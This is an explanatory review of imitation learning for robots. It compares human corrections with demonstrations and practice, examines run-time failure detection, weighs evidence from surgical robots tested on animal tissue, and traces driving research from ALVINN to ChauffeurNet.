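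*I3L* (2026) reports such a comparison on eight tasks, including four long ones on a real robot that moves around and handles objects. The starting policies succeeded 25.6% of the time. Average success rose to 58.3% with 100 more demonstrations, and to 93.9% with 100 corrections instead, collected over four rounds. Without interaction, success was therefore about 36 percentage points lower, and there were nearly seven times as many failures. On the four long real-robot tasks, corrections added 81 points, 30 more than the extra demonstrations did.

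*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) reports similar results. Training began with 200 demonstrations and added corrections in rounds of 50. At totals of 250 and 300 recordings, policies trained with corrections beat those trained on demonstrations alone across four tasks, with 20 trials per policy. Each correction started from a moment just before the failure, which the system had kept in memory. In a fifth task, turning a marker within the robot's hand, a person could not take over at all.

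These studies matched the number of recordings but not the human effort, since a supervisor has to watch the successful parts of each run as well as correct the failures. Still, the gap in *I3L* is large enough that corrections would probably produce more improvement than demonstrations for the same effort, even if each correction took twice as long as a demonstration.

Corrections can also bring little improvement. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robot arm had to push three types of plug into a power strip, with ten trials for each type. A policy trained on five hours of demonstrations succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. Two more hours of human work using HG-DAgger raised this to 6, a difference that could easily be chance. Spending the two hours instead on a small add-on policy, which corrects the original one while the robot works, raised it to 16. HIL-SERL,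 which practises with a reward for success, succeeded in 1. The experiment did not include a policy given two more hours of ordinary demonstrations, so it is better suited to comparing ways of using interaction than to measuring how much performance is lost without it.

### When offline imitation is good enough

Some offline policies already do well on real robots. *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) describes tests of a three-armed robot on six tasks, including hanging up a towel. Two sets of imitation policies succeeded in 126 and 129 of 150 trials (84% and 86%).

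The way people collect the data can matter as much as whether the policy practises. In *Learning Where it Matters* (2026), a study of fitting parts together, data from a human teleoperator produced a success rate of 30% over 50 trials. A diffusion policy that imitated automatically collected data reached 84%, because those data covered the area around the target more densely. Offline reinforcement learning on the automatic data also did well, while online reinforcement learning had a lower success rate and depended on the random starting values used in training. The robot moved by itself to collect the automatic data, but the policy being trained never controlled it during collection. A laboratory that can automate data collection may therefore gain much of the benefit of practice without running an unfinished policy.

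### Practice with rewards

Corrections still teach a policy to copy a person, while practice with rewards also lets it learn what worked in its own attempts. Lei and colleagues trained their policies in three stages on the same robots. The table gives the data they collected across all tasks and the average success rate after each stage, measured over at least 50 trials per task.

| Stage | Attempts | Hours of data collection | Average success |
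|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human demonstrations | 804 | 12.5 | 67.8% |
| Learning from batches of the policy's own attempts | 3,965 | 45.3 | 91.8% |
| Learning continuously while the robot works | 3,037 | 39.5 | 100% |

Lei and colleagues call the second stage offline reinforcement learning because training happens between batches, but it still involves online interaction.

The 32-point difference between the first and last stages overstates the effect of practice itself, because the practised policies also had nearly eight times as many hours of data. In *I3L*, extra demonstrations alone produced about half as much improvement as corrections did, and extra data may have had a similar effect here. The perfect scores are also consistent with a true failure rate as high as almost 6% on tasks with 50 trials, and about 1.2% on towel folding, where one version succeeded in all 250 trials.

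Amin and colleagues studied the longer jobs of folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Their method, Recap, lets a large policy learn from both good and bad attempts.

1. A second network, the value function, looks at the scene and predicts how many steps remain before the task is finished. Failed attempts carry a large penalty.
2. The program checks whether each recorded chunk made more progress than expected. If the prediction falls from 500 steps to 420 while the robot takes 50, the robot has gained 30 steps. This gain is called the advantage.
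3. The policy trains on all the chunks, each labelled in words as having a positive or negative advantage. Human corrections always receive the positive label.
4. In use, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went with good progress.

Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour in espresso making and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For espresso, *π∗0.6* (2025), the first version of the paper, defines success as finishing every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake such as a spill. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

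Amin and colleagues trained the comparison policy with offline reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each task, without letting it practise. The difference therefore measures what on-robot experience adds to a strong offline system, rather than to imitation alone. They tested each policy that had practised in the same setting where it practised, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

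Practice on this scale takes a lot of robot time and human work. Each round of box assembly took 600 unsupervised attempts and 360 with a person ready to intervene. With a limit of ten minutes per attempt, a round could take up to 160 hours of robot time. People still had to judge the results and reset the scene. The first round reduced the number of boxes assembled per hour, and the second doubled it.

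Xu and colleagues reduce the amount of practice by limiting it to the critical phase. A small network learns to adjust the chunks that the large policy proposes, and training discourages large adjustments. Success at driving a tiny screw rose from 20% to 65%. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that 15 minutes of robot data, collected within a two-hour session, were enough for plugging in a network cable. The median insertion time fell from 228 steps to 66, or from about 4.6 seconds to 1.3. Human teleoperators took 146 steps.

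On the same cable task, DAgger reached a success rate similar to the practised policy's but improved speed much less. The practised policy had learned to press the plug against the socket and wiggle it, which nobody had demonstrated. Corrections may therefore recover most of the reliability that offline imitation loses on an easy task, but an imitator cannot learn that a faster method is better.

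### Adapting without a supervisor

Yoon and Seo tried to keep the benefits of interaction without rewards or human corrections. After offline training, their method, RAIL, continues to learn from the policy's actions during use. A discriminator scores how closely each new action resembles expert behaviour, and RAIL trains the policy to clone its own actions with weights based on those scores.

The discriminator is essential. In simulations, a policy that treated all its own actions as expert examples got substantially worse because it learned to repeat its mistakes. RAIL improved, and did better than GAIL, an older method that combines a discriminator with trial and error.

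RAIL updates its policy only when the situation is unfamiliar. It fits one probability density to the expert's situations and another to the extra recordings, then averages the two for each new situation. The policy starts to update if the average stays below 0.4 for more than 20 steps. Compared with constant updating, this rule improved the scores and cut training time by about 54%.

These results come entirely from simulated running figures, so they cannot show what the method would recover on a real robot. The discriminator also recognises only behaviour that resembles the recordings. A good solution for a new kind of socket may look unlike anything the expert did, and RAIL would then give it a low weight.

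### Detecting unfamiliar situations while the robot works

A robot that cannot practise can still stop and ask for help. A run-time detector scores each recent stretch of observations and actions, w, and raises an alarm when the score f(w) exceeds a threshold λ. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold from successful runs, so a high score means the robot is behaving differently from how it does in those runs.

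Conformal prediction is a common way to choose λ for a given rate of false alarms. Suppose the policy completes 50 successful runs. The program takes the highest score from each run and sorts the 50 values from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, it sets λ to the value in position (50 + 1) × 0.95, rounded up to 49. A new successful run then has about a 4% chance of triggering an alarm. The program uses the highest score in each run because the chance of a false alarm accumulates over the run. A detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each of 100 independent stretches would trigger at least one in 63% of successful runs.

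The guarantee does not cover missed failures, and it assumes new runs take place under the same conditions as the 50. A new tablecloth could raise every score without making the task harder. *FIDeL*, the system in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), therefore passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which dismisses changes that do not threaten the task. This should reduce false alarms, but the model can also dismiss a real failure.

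Setting the detector's threshold from the policy's own runs requires letting the policy act before the detector is ready. FIDeL sets the threshold from the expert's demonstrations, which keeps the process offline. But a cloned policy's normal behaviour differs slightly from the expert's, so the actual false-alarm rate may differ from the nominal rate once the policy is in control.

Missed failures and false alarms both matter in practice. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 80% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate, and the policy fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. The detector would catch 80 failures, miss 20 and interrupt 45 successful runs, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. An alarm must also come early enough to help. *Rewind-IL* (2026) combines detection with a return to an earlier state, which suits a missed grasp but cannot undo a coffee spill.

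Measuring the rate of missed failures gets harder as policies improve. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one failure in ten, researchers would need to see it catch 29 failures in a row. The corrected policies in *I3L* failed about 6% of the time, so collecting 29 failures would take roughly 475 runs.

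## Surgical robots tested on animal tissue and live animals

A surgical robot cannot undo a cut, so researchers test surgical policies in stages. They start with plastic models of organs, called phantoms, then move to organs from dead animals and finally to live animals. Two studies tested imitation learning at the later stages. In one, a robot clipped and cut the tubes of pig gallbladders outside the body. In the other, a robot removed the appendix from live rabbits.

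### SRT-H

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon must close and cut the duct that carries bile and the artery that supplies blood. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot, whose arms surgeons normally steer from a console, to do this part of the operation.

The job has 17 steps. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube, cuts it, and does the same with the right tube. After each clip or cut, the instrument returns to a starting position, where a person can load the next clip or change the tool.

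SRT-H divides the work between two networks. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes how they interact.

1. Every three seconds, a planner looks at the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera that surgeons use to see inside the body. It names the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube.
2. The planner also decides whether the robot needs a correction. If so, it chooses one of 18 kinds, such as moving the right arm to the right.
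3. A low-level policy receives the corrective instruction if there is one, and otherwise the name of the step.
4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two wrist cameras, and predicts about two seconds of movement. The robot carries out 20 or 30 time steps of this chunk before the policy predicts again.

The planner identified the right step 97% of the time, correctly determined whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, and chose the right correction 70% of the time. A wrong correction often does little harm because the planner can issue another one three seconds later, but it matters more if the robot is about to close a clip or a blade.

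### Staged failures

Expert recordings contain few recoveries from mistakes, so Kim and colleagues produced some on purpose. The operator put the instruments in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp or misaligning the grippers, and then recorded the recovery. In training, the low-level policy received a flag marking each recording as an ordinary demonstration or a recovery.

Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the recordings in *ImitateCholec*. The archive contains 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries from 34 pig gallbladders, a total of 18,343 recordings lasting about 20 hours. Accounts of SRT-H often give lower figures. For example, *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports roughly 16,000 sequences and 17 hours from the same number of gallbladders. Both figures are about one seventh lower, which may be because the team trained on most of the archive and kept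 the rest for validation.

Either number makes the dataset sound richer than it is. Each recording covers one step and lasts four or five seconds on average. To get hundreds of recordings from one gallbladder, the operators used clips that did not latch and stopped the scissors before they closed. They made the real cut only in the last repetition, so the dataset contains about two real cuts per gallbladder.

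Two research assistants without clinical jobs gave the demonstrations, after a surgical resident had trained them. One assistant recorded 94% of the demonstrations. Foster and colleagues' theorem suggests that this helps, since a consistent expert is easier to clone. But the robot then learns mostly the technique of one person who is not a surgeon.

*SurgeCount* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges and learned from its own failures instead of staged ones. As in HG-DAgger, an operator takes over when the policy begins to fail, and the recovery is added to the demonstrations. *SurgeCount* calls this "offline" DAgger, but the policy still has to control the robot while the data is collected. Failures are acceptable when a robot handles sponges away from the patient, but not when it holds scissors near an artery.

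### Practice on dead tissue

SRT-H was also only partly offline. After training it on the recordings, Kim and colleagues refined its planner with DAgger on dead tissue, using natural-language instructions as the labels. The low-level policy still learned its movements from recordings.

The project page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), lists four reduced versions of the system, each missing one part: the corrective instructions, the wrist cameras, the DAgger stage or the division into two networks. To find out which parts mattered, Kim and colleagues compared the versions on success, time taken and ability to recover from bad positions. They conclude that the two-level design improved recovery. The version without DAgger is the closest to offline imitation, but the headline result does not apply to it because the robot in the main test had learned from practice.

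### Eight successes in eight attempts

The full system completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which had appeared in training. It had to correct itself to do so, about six times per procedure according to ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans*.

The 95% interval for the true success rate after eight successes in a row runs from 63% to 100%. It excludes rates that would make the observed result too surprising, with a 2.5% allowance at each end. If the true rate is p, the chance of eight successes in a row is p⁸, and setting p⁸ = 0.025 gives the lower limit of p = 0.63. At that rate, the robot would fail on more than a third of patients.

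The same data look better when counted by step. Eight runs of 17 steps make 136 successes, and if the steps were independent, the lower limit on the success rate for a single step would be 97.3%. But at that rate, the chance of completing all 17 steps is again 63%. A long operation therefore needs a higher success rate per step than a small test can establish. To show that the whole procedure succeeds at least 99% of the time, the robot would need 368 consecutive successful runs.

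The interval also applies only to gallbladders like those in the test. People had already done the delicate dissection that exposes the two tubes. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs when collecting training data because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A third robot arm also held the organ still. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye in place of blood.

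In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly than an expert surgeon, but took nearly 41% longer. Both made the movements of the operation with instruments modified not to clip or cut, so that they could work on the same tissue. The comparison therefore measures only movement and speed, and cannot show which would have operated better.

### Recording ordinary instruments

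SRT-H learned from recordings of people controlling the robot it would later run on. Surgeons do most keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, and hospitals keep video of these operations but no record of how the instruments moved. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a US sample from 2012 to 2019 in which surgeons used hand-held instruments for three quarters of keyhole abdominal operations.

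Yee and colleagues built a small device that clips to the shaft of an ordinary instrument, outside the body. It relies on the trocar, the tube through which the instrument enters the abdomen. Because the trocar holds the shaft at a fixed pivot point, the instrument can only tilt in two directions, roll, and slide in or out. A motion sensor measures the tilt and roll. A light sensor measures the distance from the device to the trocar. Subtracting this from the distance between the device and the instrument's tip gives the insertion depth. A magnetic sensor on the handle measures how far the jaws are open.

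The device measured depth to within 1.36 mm and angles to within half a degree when tested against a robot arm that moved the instrument along a known path. Reaching that accuracy required a timing correction, because depth readings in the first version arrived about a third of a second after the angle readings, a delay of more than three actions at ten actions a second. Without the correction, the recordings would have taught the policy to coordinate movements that had not happened together.

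The surgeon used the device on four live rabbits, with approval from an animal ethics committee. After removing faulty recordings, the team had 849 demonstrations totaling 135 minutes. As with the gallbladders, most were rehearsals, in which the surgeon pressed the pedal of the electrosurgical tool with the current off. The tool cuts and seals tissue with an electric current. The surgeon divided the appendix only in the last recording from each animal, so the policy learned from at most four real cuts.

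The device can record ordinary human operations without changing them, so it adds little risk for patients. But a surgeon could not repeat the same cut 200 times on a patient, which limits what the device can do for human surgery. At one demonstration per operation, collecting 849 demonstrations would take 849 operations.

### Thirty-one designs in a simulator

The policy uses diffusion to predict 1.6 seconds of movement for both instruments from the endoscope image and the position of each shaft. Yee and colleagues left out how far the jaws were open, although the device records it, because the policy otherwise learned to keep closing jaws that were already closed. This shortcut predicts the recordings well, since jaws that are closed at one moment are usually closed at the next, but a policy that relies on it doesn't learn when to open or close them.

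The team compared 31 designs before testing on a live animal. They trained each design on 533 demonstrations from two dead rabbits, and ran many of them 16 times each in a simulator with organs modeled from depth images of the real ones. They counted a safety violation whenever the shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the trocar, which in a patient would lever it against the abdominal wall. Counting violations alone would favor a policy that does nothing, so they chose the design that most often lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed the jaws on tissue without a violation.

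Yee and colleagues' most informative comparison was between leaving their vision network unchanged and retraining some of its last blocks (groups of layers) on the surgical recordings. The network, DINOv3, had already been trained to extract features using a large collection of general images.

| Blocks retrained | Validation error | Runs with a safety violation | Runs that completed the approach safely |
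|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| Last one | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Last two | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last three | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Last four | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

With each extra block, the policy predicted the surgeon's recorded actions better, but its safety either stayed the same or got worse. Earlier work with robomimic had shown that validation error can be a poor guide to success. Here, selecting the design with the lowest error in the table would have meant selecting the one with the most violations.

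In other comparisons, too, lower validation error accompanied worse performance. An older type of vision network had a lower validation error than the untouched DINOv3, 0.145 against 0.152, but 88% of its runs had violations, compared with 6% for DINOv3. When the researchers skipped the timing correction, validation error fell to 0.138, lower than any value in the table, but the share of runs that safely lifted the appendix fell from 81% to 19%. Without the correction, the validation recordings had the same timing fault as the training data, so a policy could score well by reproducing the fault.

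A similar explanation may apply to the retrained blocks. All the training recordings came from one day and two animals, and retraining lets the network adapt to the lighting and tissue in those images. Recordings held back from the same day would have the same lighting and tissue, so the adaptation would lower validation error without helping in any other setting.

The simulator results may not carry over to real tissue, because the policies learned from camera images of real tissue and the simulator showed them computer-generated ones. A network that has adapted closely to real images might fail in the simulator because the pictures look artificial, and do better on a real rabbit. The chosen design did worse in the simulator, where it committed violations in 19% of runs, than on a dead rabbit, where it committed none in about 18 minutes of control over 15 sessions. Yee and colleagues ran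 only that design on real tissue, so nobody knows whether the design with four retrained blocks would have been dangerous there.

Each design was also run only 16 times, so 6% is one run and 69% is eleven. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between one violation and three easily could be, and the choice between the top two rows partly depends on it.

The simulator results also supported action chunking. When the policy carried out one action per prediction instead of three, violations rose from 19% to 69%, although validation error was unchanged because the network was the same.

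### Four live rabbits

For the live operations, Yee and colleagues trained the chosen design from scratch on the 849 demonstrations. They could not let the policy practise on animals, and they no longer trusted average validation error, so they set pass marks in advance for specific events. On the last 5% of the recordings, the policy had to detect every jaw closure and rarely fire the electrosurgical tool at the wrong moment.

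In each of four new rabbits, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed control to the policy, and pressed a key to indicate the current phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cutting site or cutting. A separate network was meant to recognise these phases from video, but it had failed on the dead rabbit, typically jumping to the final phase within about 11 seconds. On the live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's choice of phase only 24.6% of the time.

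The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, each time in a single run without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one robot arm started close to its joint limits. A safety controller stopped it before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation with no visible abnormality.

Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. That rate is for the whole system, including the robot arms. Once the policy had control, it succeeded in all three attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from 29% to 100%. The policy controlled the instruments for 34, 17 and 15 seconds, so the evidence from live animals covers just over a minute.

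The shafts never strayed more than 0.84 mm from the trocar, well within the safety limit of 5 mm. The cutting jaws were closed at every recorded moment when the policy activated the current, but the software allowed the current only if the jaws were closed, the policy had commanded it twice in a row and the operator had enabled it. The jaw result is therefore evidence that the software lock worked, but little evidence of what the policy had learned.

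In two of the successful operations, two of the six measurements of the instruments' starting position were outside the range in the demonstrations. This is mildly encouraging evidence that the policy can handle covariate shift, but the operations were short, so small errors had little time to grow.

Yee and colleagues argue that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue. As evidence, they report that starting from a policy trained on dead rabbits made no difference to the pass marks and clearly improved validation error only when they used a quarter of the live recordings. The dead-tissue data therefore added little once live data were plentiful. They did not try a policy trained on dead tissue alone in a live animal, which would have tested the claim directly. Their argument also relies on offline measures, and their main finding is that these measures are weak.

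### Estimating movement from video

Hospitals already have many surgical videos, so a method that recovered movements from them would need no new procedures or sensors. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) estimates an instrument's position and orientation by adjusting a computer model of it until the rendered image matches the video frame. The average error was 6.3 mm and 4.1 degrees for a needle driver, and 9.5 mm and 7.0 degrees for curved scissors.

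An error of 6 mm is large compared with a bile duct, but the training uses only the movement from one frame to the next, so a constant error in position cancels out. Chen and colleagues also mix the videos with accurate recordings from phantoms and give the videos half the weight. The model can then learn precise movement from the phantom recordings and what real tissue looks like from the videos.

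The experiments covered two tasks, picking up a needle and cutting a clipped tube next to the gallbladder, with 20 trials per condition. The table shows the results for ACT, a small network that predicts actions in chunks and was not trained beforehand on other robots.

| Task and test setting | Phantom recordings only | With video added |
|---|---|---|
| Needle, on the training phantom | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
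| Needle, on pig liver and gallbladder | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Needle, on chicken breast with fake blood | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Cutting, on the training phantom | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Cutting, on normal pig tissue | 3 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Cutting, on abnormal pig tissue | 3 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

High success on a phantom does not guarantee success on real tissue. A policy trained on a phantom succeeded 85% of the time on that phantom but only 5% of the time on real tissue, and doubling the number of phantom demonstrations did not help. The improvement from video on normal pig tissue is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% intervals are 3% to 38% without video and 46% to 88% with it. The results on chicken breast are much less certain.

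"Abnormal" here means that the duct and artery were swapped or that the dissection was incomplete. SRT-H's training data excluded organs with unusual anatomy, although patients who have it also need surgery. Ten successes in 20 is a clear improvement over three, but still far too few for surgery.

The needle videos came mainly from public collections of surgical recordings. Chen and colleagues took the cutting videos from *ImitateCholec*, which show the same type of robot operating on dead pig organs, and replaced the recorded movements with estimates. The large gains in cutting therefore come from footage that closely resembled the test. Footage from many hospitals, with different cameras and bleeding patients, might help less.

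Chen and colleagues also tested whether the estimated movements matter or whether seeing real tissue is enough. They trained policies with every movement in the needle videos set to zero. Across three kinds of policy, these succeeded on tissue only 2.5 percentage points more often than policies trained without the videos, while policies trained with the estimated movements succeeded 16.7 points more often. This comparison overstates the value of the estimates, because labels of zero teach a policy to hold still when it sees real tissue. A fairer test would have used the videos to train only the part of the network that processes images.

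Yee and colleagues doubt that estimates from video are accurate enough. In their simulator, the version without the timing correction had a depth error of 2.7 mm and rarely lifted the appendix. Without the correction, depth was also out of sync with the other movements, which may hurt performance more than a larger but steady error. The two studies used different tasks and robots, so their results don't establish how accurate the labels need to be.

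### Pooling recordings from many hospitals

Another way to get more data is to combine what many groups already have. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 780 hours of video with matching robot movements from more than 50 institutions and 20 types of robot. *ImitateCholec*, the largest earlier public dataset from a single surgical robot, has about 20 hours.

Operations on people account for 499 of the 780 hours, and live animals for only 3. One manufacturer, CMR Surgical, supplied 489 of the 499 hours from its Versius robot. Chen and colleagues note that manufacturers and regulations often restrict access to the movements recorded in hospitals, so the growth of such collections may depend on a few companies.

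Nelson and colleagues used the collection to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model, and then fine-tuned it on about six hours of suturing demonstrations. The robot had to pick up a needle, pass it between its grippers, push it through a silicone pad, pull it out and tie a knot. GR00T-H completed the whole sequence in 5 of 20 trials. Three other policies, including ACT and the model GR00T-H was built from, never completed it.

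Errors accumulated from stage to stage. GR00T-H still had all 20 trials going after the needle changed grippers, 12 after it went through the pad, and 5 at the end (95% interval for the success rate: 9% to 49%). The difference from zero is only just larger than chance would explain, so the ranking of the policies at the earlier stages is useful supporting evidence. After the needle went through the pad, ACT and the original model each had four trials left, compared with 12 for GR00T-H.

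The team also tested GR00T-H on pork belly, running ten trials of each of 29 separate suturing steps. The success rate averaged 64% across steps, which is not the chance of finishing a suture. The robot picked up the needle and tied the knots in every trial, but the two steps that cut the thread succeeded in only 2 and 3 of 10 trials. Nelson and colleagues list ten steps with weaker results, including those two. At the measured rates, a robot would complete these ten in a row about once in 4,500 attempts, though in practice it could retry some steps, which would improve the odds.

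Pooled data gave GR00T-H an advantage in some tests by other teams but not in others. When Chen and colleagues trained policies on phantom recordings alone, GR00T-H picked up the needle on pig liver in 8 of 20 trials and ACT in 1. After they added video, each policy succeeded in 10. Yee and colleagues tried 24 versions of GR00T-H in a simulator, and none closed the jaws on tissue. Their setup used general-purpose robot arms holding ordinary surgical instruments, which may have been too different from the robots in the pooled data.

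A robot can learn a narrower task from fewer demonstrations. Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, used 120 demonstrations on a phantom to train a robot assistant to hold a section of bowel taut while a surgeon works on it. The surgeon points to the spot with an instrument, and the robot grasps the bowel there, waits until the surgeon has grasped the other end, and pulls. The network has a separate output for each of the task's five phases, and learns from labelled recordings to recognise the current phase.

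This policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on the phantom, compared with 10 for ordinary ACT and none for either of two large general-purpose models. Without further training, it then succeeded in 12 of 15 trials on bowel from dead pigs (95% interval 52% to 96%). Mazza and colleagues also tried it in live pigs but give no success rate. They report that it sometimes failed to grasp the bowel because it could not estimate depth accurately enough. Studies in this field typically measure success on dead tissue but give only a few examples from live animals, so it is hard to say how much performance a policy loses when the tissue moves and bleeds.

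### Learned policies and remote control in people

No trial published up to December 2026 appears to have used a policy learned from demonstrations to move the instruments in a human patient. New Atlas reports that SRT-H is not yet ready for patients and that its developers expect it to be ready within the decade. *Open-H-Embodiment* includes 499 hours of recordings of surgeons operating on patients. A policy can be trained on such data, but Nelson and colleagues tested the resulting policy only on phantoms and pork.

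News about surgical robots often does not clearly distinguish learned autonomy from teleoperation. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025) describes a trial in people in which a surgeon controlled the robot. According to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, the same robot uses AI to analyse images, identify tissues in the eye and guide its arms safely, which assists a surgeon rather than copying one. In work published in July 2026, surgeons in San Diego removed a pig's gallbladder using humanoid robots that they steered remotely, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

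The most ambitious claim of autonomy in a live animal comes from a company, Shanghai MedBot. According to Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck*, its Toumai robot removed the gallbladder of a live pig using a model trained on 23,000 recorded operations. It completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and the rest after minor corrections. If the account is accurate, this went further than SRT-H, which worked on dead organs and did only the clipping and cutting. But one operation is very little evidence of reliability, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5%. The company says the robot needs further testing and is not approved for use on people.

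Autonomy may reach patients sooner through tasks that do not involve cutting. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that moved the camera autonomously throughout whole operations in living subjects. Compared with human assistance, it gave better views, and the surgeons reported a lower workload. A badly aimed camera interrupts the operation, but the surgeon can usually correct it before anyone is harmed. In Ross and colleagues' terms, the recoverability parameter μ is small, so testing a cloned policy is far safer on camera control than on cutting.

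## Driving: recorded traffic, simulators and vehicles on the road

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by people working for Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis in American cities. That is far more than any medical or robotic dataset described above; the largest collection of surgical robot recordings holds 780 hours.

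Driving produces many demonstrations because people drive anyway. A car with cameras and other sensors records an expert demonstration whenever someone drives it, whereas a surgical demonstration needs a surgeon, a robot and tissue. The sensors also record every other road user nearby. To measure how useful these extra recordings are, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models without the test car's own path and then tested how well the models predicted it. Ten miles of observing other drivers improved the models' predictions about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

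Almost all of these hours show competent people making uneventful journeys. A policy also needs to learn what to do after drifting towards a parked car, and because practising this on a public street would be unsafe, developers use simulators. Some, such as CARLA, contain artificial towns. Newer ones, such as AlpaSim and HUGSIM, reconstruct real streets from recordings and render what the car's cameras would have seen wherever the policy steers. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that simulators can supply rare and risky situations on demand, but need careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic.

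Learning to follow an empty lane takes little data. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a clone on 3.3 hours of simulated driving, mostly by an autopilot. At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has a horizon of 1,200 decisions, yet the clone drove alone for hours without a collision. Kieto observed these runs informally, not in a controlled test, and the simulator gave the policy the exact position of the lane. Recovering from mistakes and dealing with other road users are harder problems.

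### ALVINN and its shifted images

Recovery has been a problem since the early days of driving by neural network. Pomerleau (1988), in *ALVINN*, trained a small network on simulated road images and used it to steer a test vehicle along real roads. Differences between the simulated and real roads soon caused problems. Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on roads that curved less than the test road had trouble at a sharp bend.

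Pomerleau then trained the network while a person drove the van, as *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the images included no examples of steering back to it, and software supplied them.

1. The system took a camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, and the driver's current steering direction.
2. It shifted and rotated the image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees.
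3. It labelled each new image with the steering direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead.
4. The 15 images replaced 15 older ones in a set of 200, the network trained on the whole set once, and the cycle began again.

About 50 cycles, which took five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour, were enough to train the network. It could then steer at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile. The right label for each shifted image could be calculated from geometry because the camera's position was known and nothing else on the road had to respond.

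The shifted images could not correct every fault in the data. On a dirt road with a ditch on its right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. When Pomerleau sent the van the other way, the ditch was on the left and the van swerved from side to side.

### ChauffeurNet's artificial mistakes

Artificial examples are harder to produce for driving in traffic. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy at Waymo on up to 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. The policy took a map drawn from above, with other road users shown as boxes, and produced a path for the car to follow. With plain behaviour cloning, the car in simulation got stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or hit it.

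A shortcut in the data made cloning less reliable. The input included the car's recent motion, so a policy could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car was already slowing down, as it always was in the recordings because a human had begun to brake. Such a policy would never stop in closed-loop testing, where no human brakes first. Bansal and colleagues removed the motion history from half the training examples to force the policy to use the sign.

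They also invented mistakes. They took the midpoint of a recorded path, moved it by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path from the original start through the new point to the original end. Because the input was a drawing, they could redraw the scene from the new position. Some altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The researchers kept those and added penalties to the training objective, including this one:

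collision penalty = average over the map of (probability that the car covers a spot) × (1 if another object covers it, 0 if not)

The recordings contain no collisions, so without the altered paths, the penalty would fall to nearly zero once the policy predicted paths close to the recorded ones, and the policy would learn nothing more from it. In the final version, the researchers also switched off the imitation term at random for half the examples, which gave the penalties more influence.

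Bansal and colleagues simulated 20 approaches to a parked car. Plain cloning and the partly improved versions hit it about half the time, and the final version hit it 10% of the time. In another test, the car started off-centre before a bend. The plain clone recovered in none of the 20 attempts, and the final version recovered in all of them. The final version also drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional planning software. However, it made larger errors than the plain clone on held-out recordings, so this open-loop test ranked the worse driver first. Validation error later misranked surgical policies for rabbits in the same way.

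Researchers still use artificial mistakes, now on a much larger scale. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes almost 10.9 million flawed paths, made by changing the speed of expert driving, moving the car onto pavements or into oncoming lanes, and forcing collisions.

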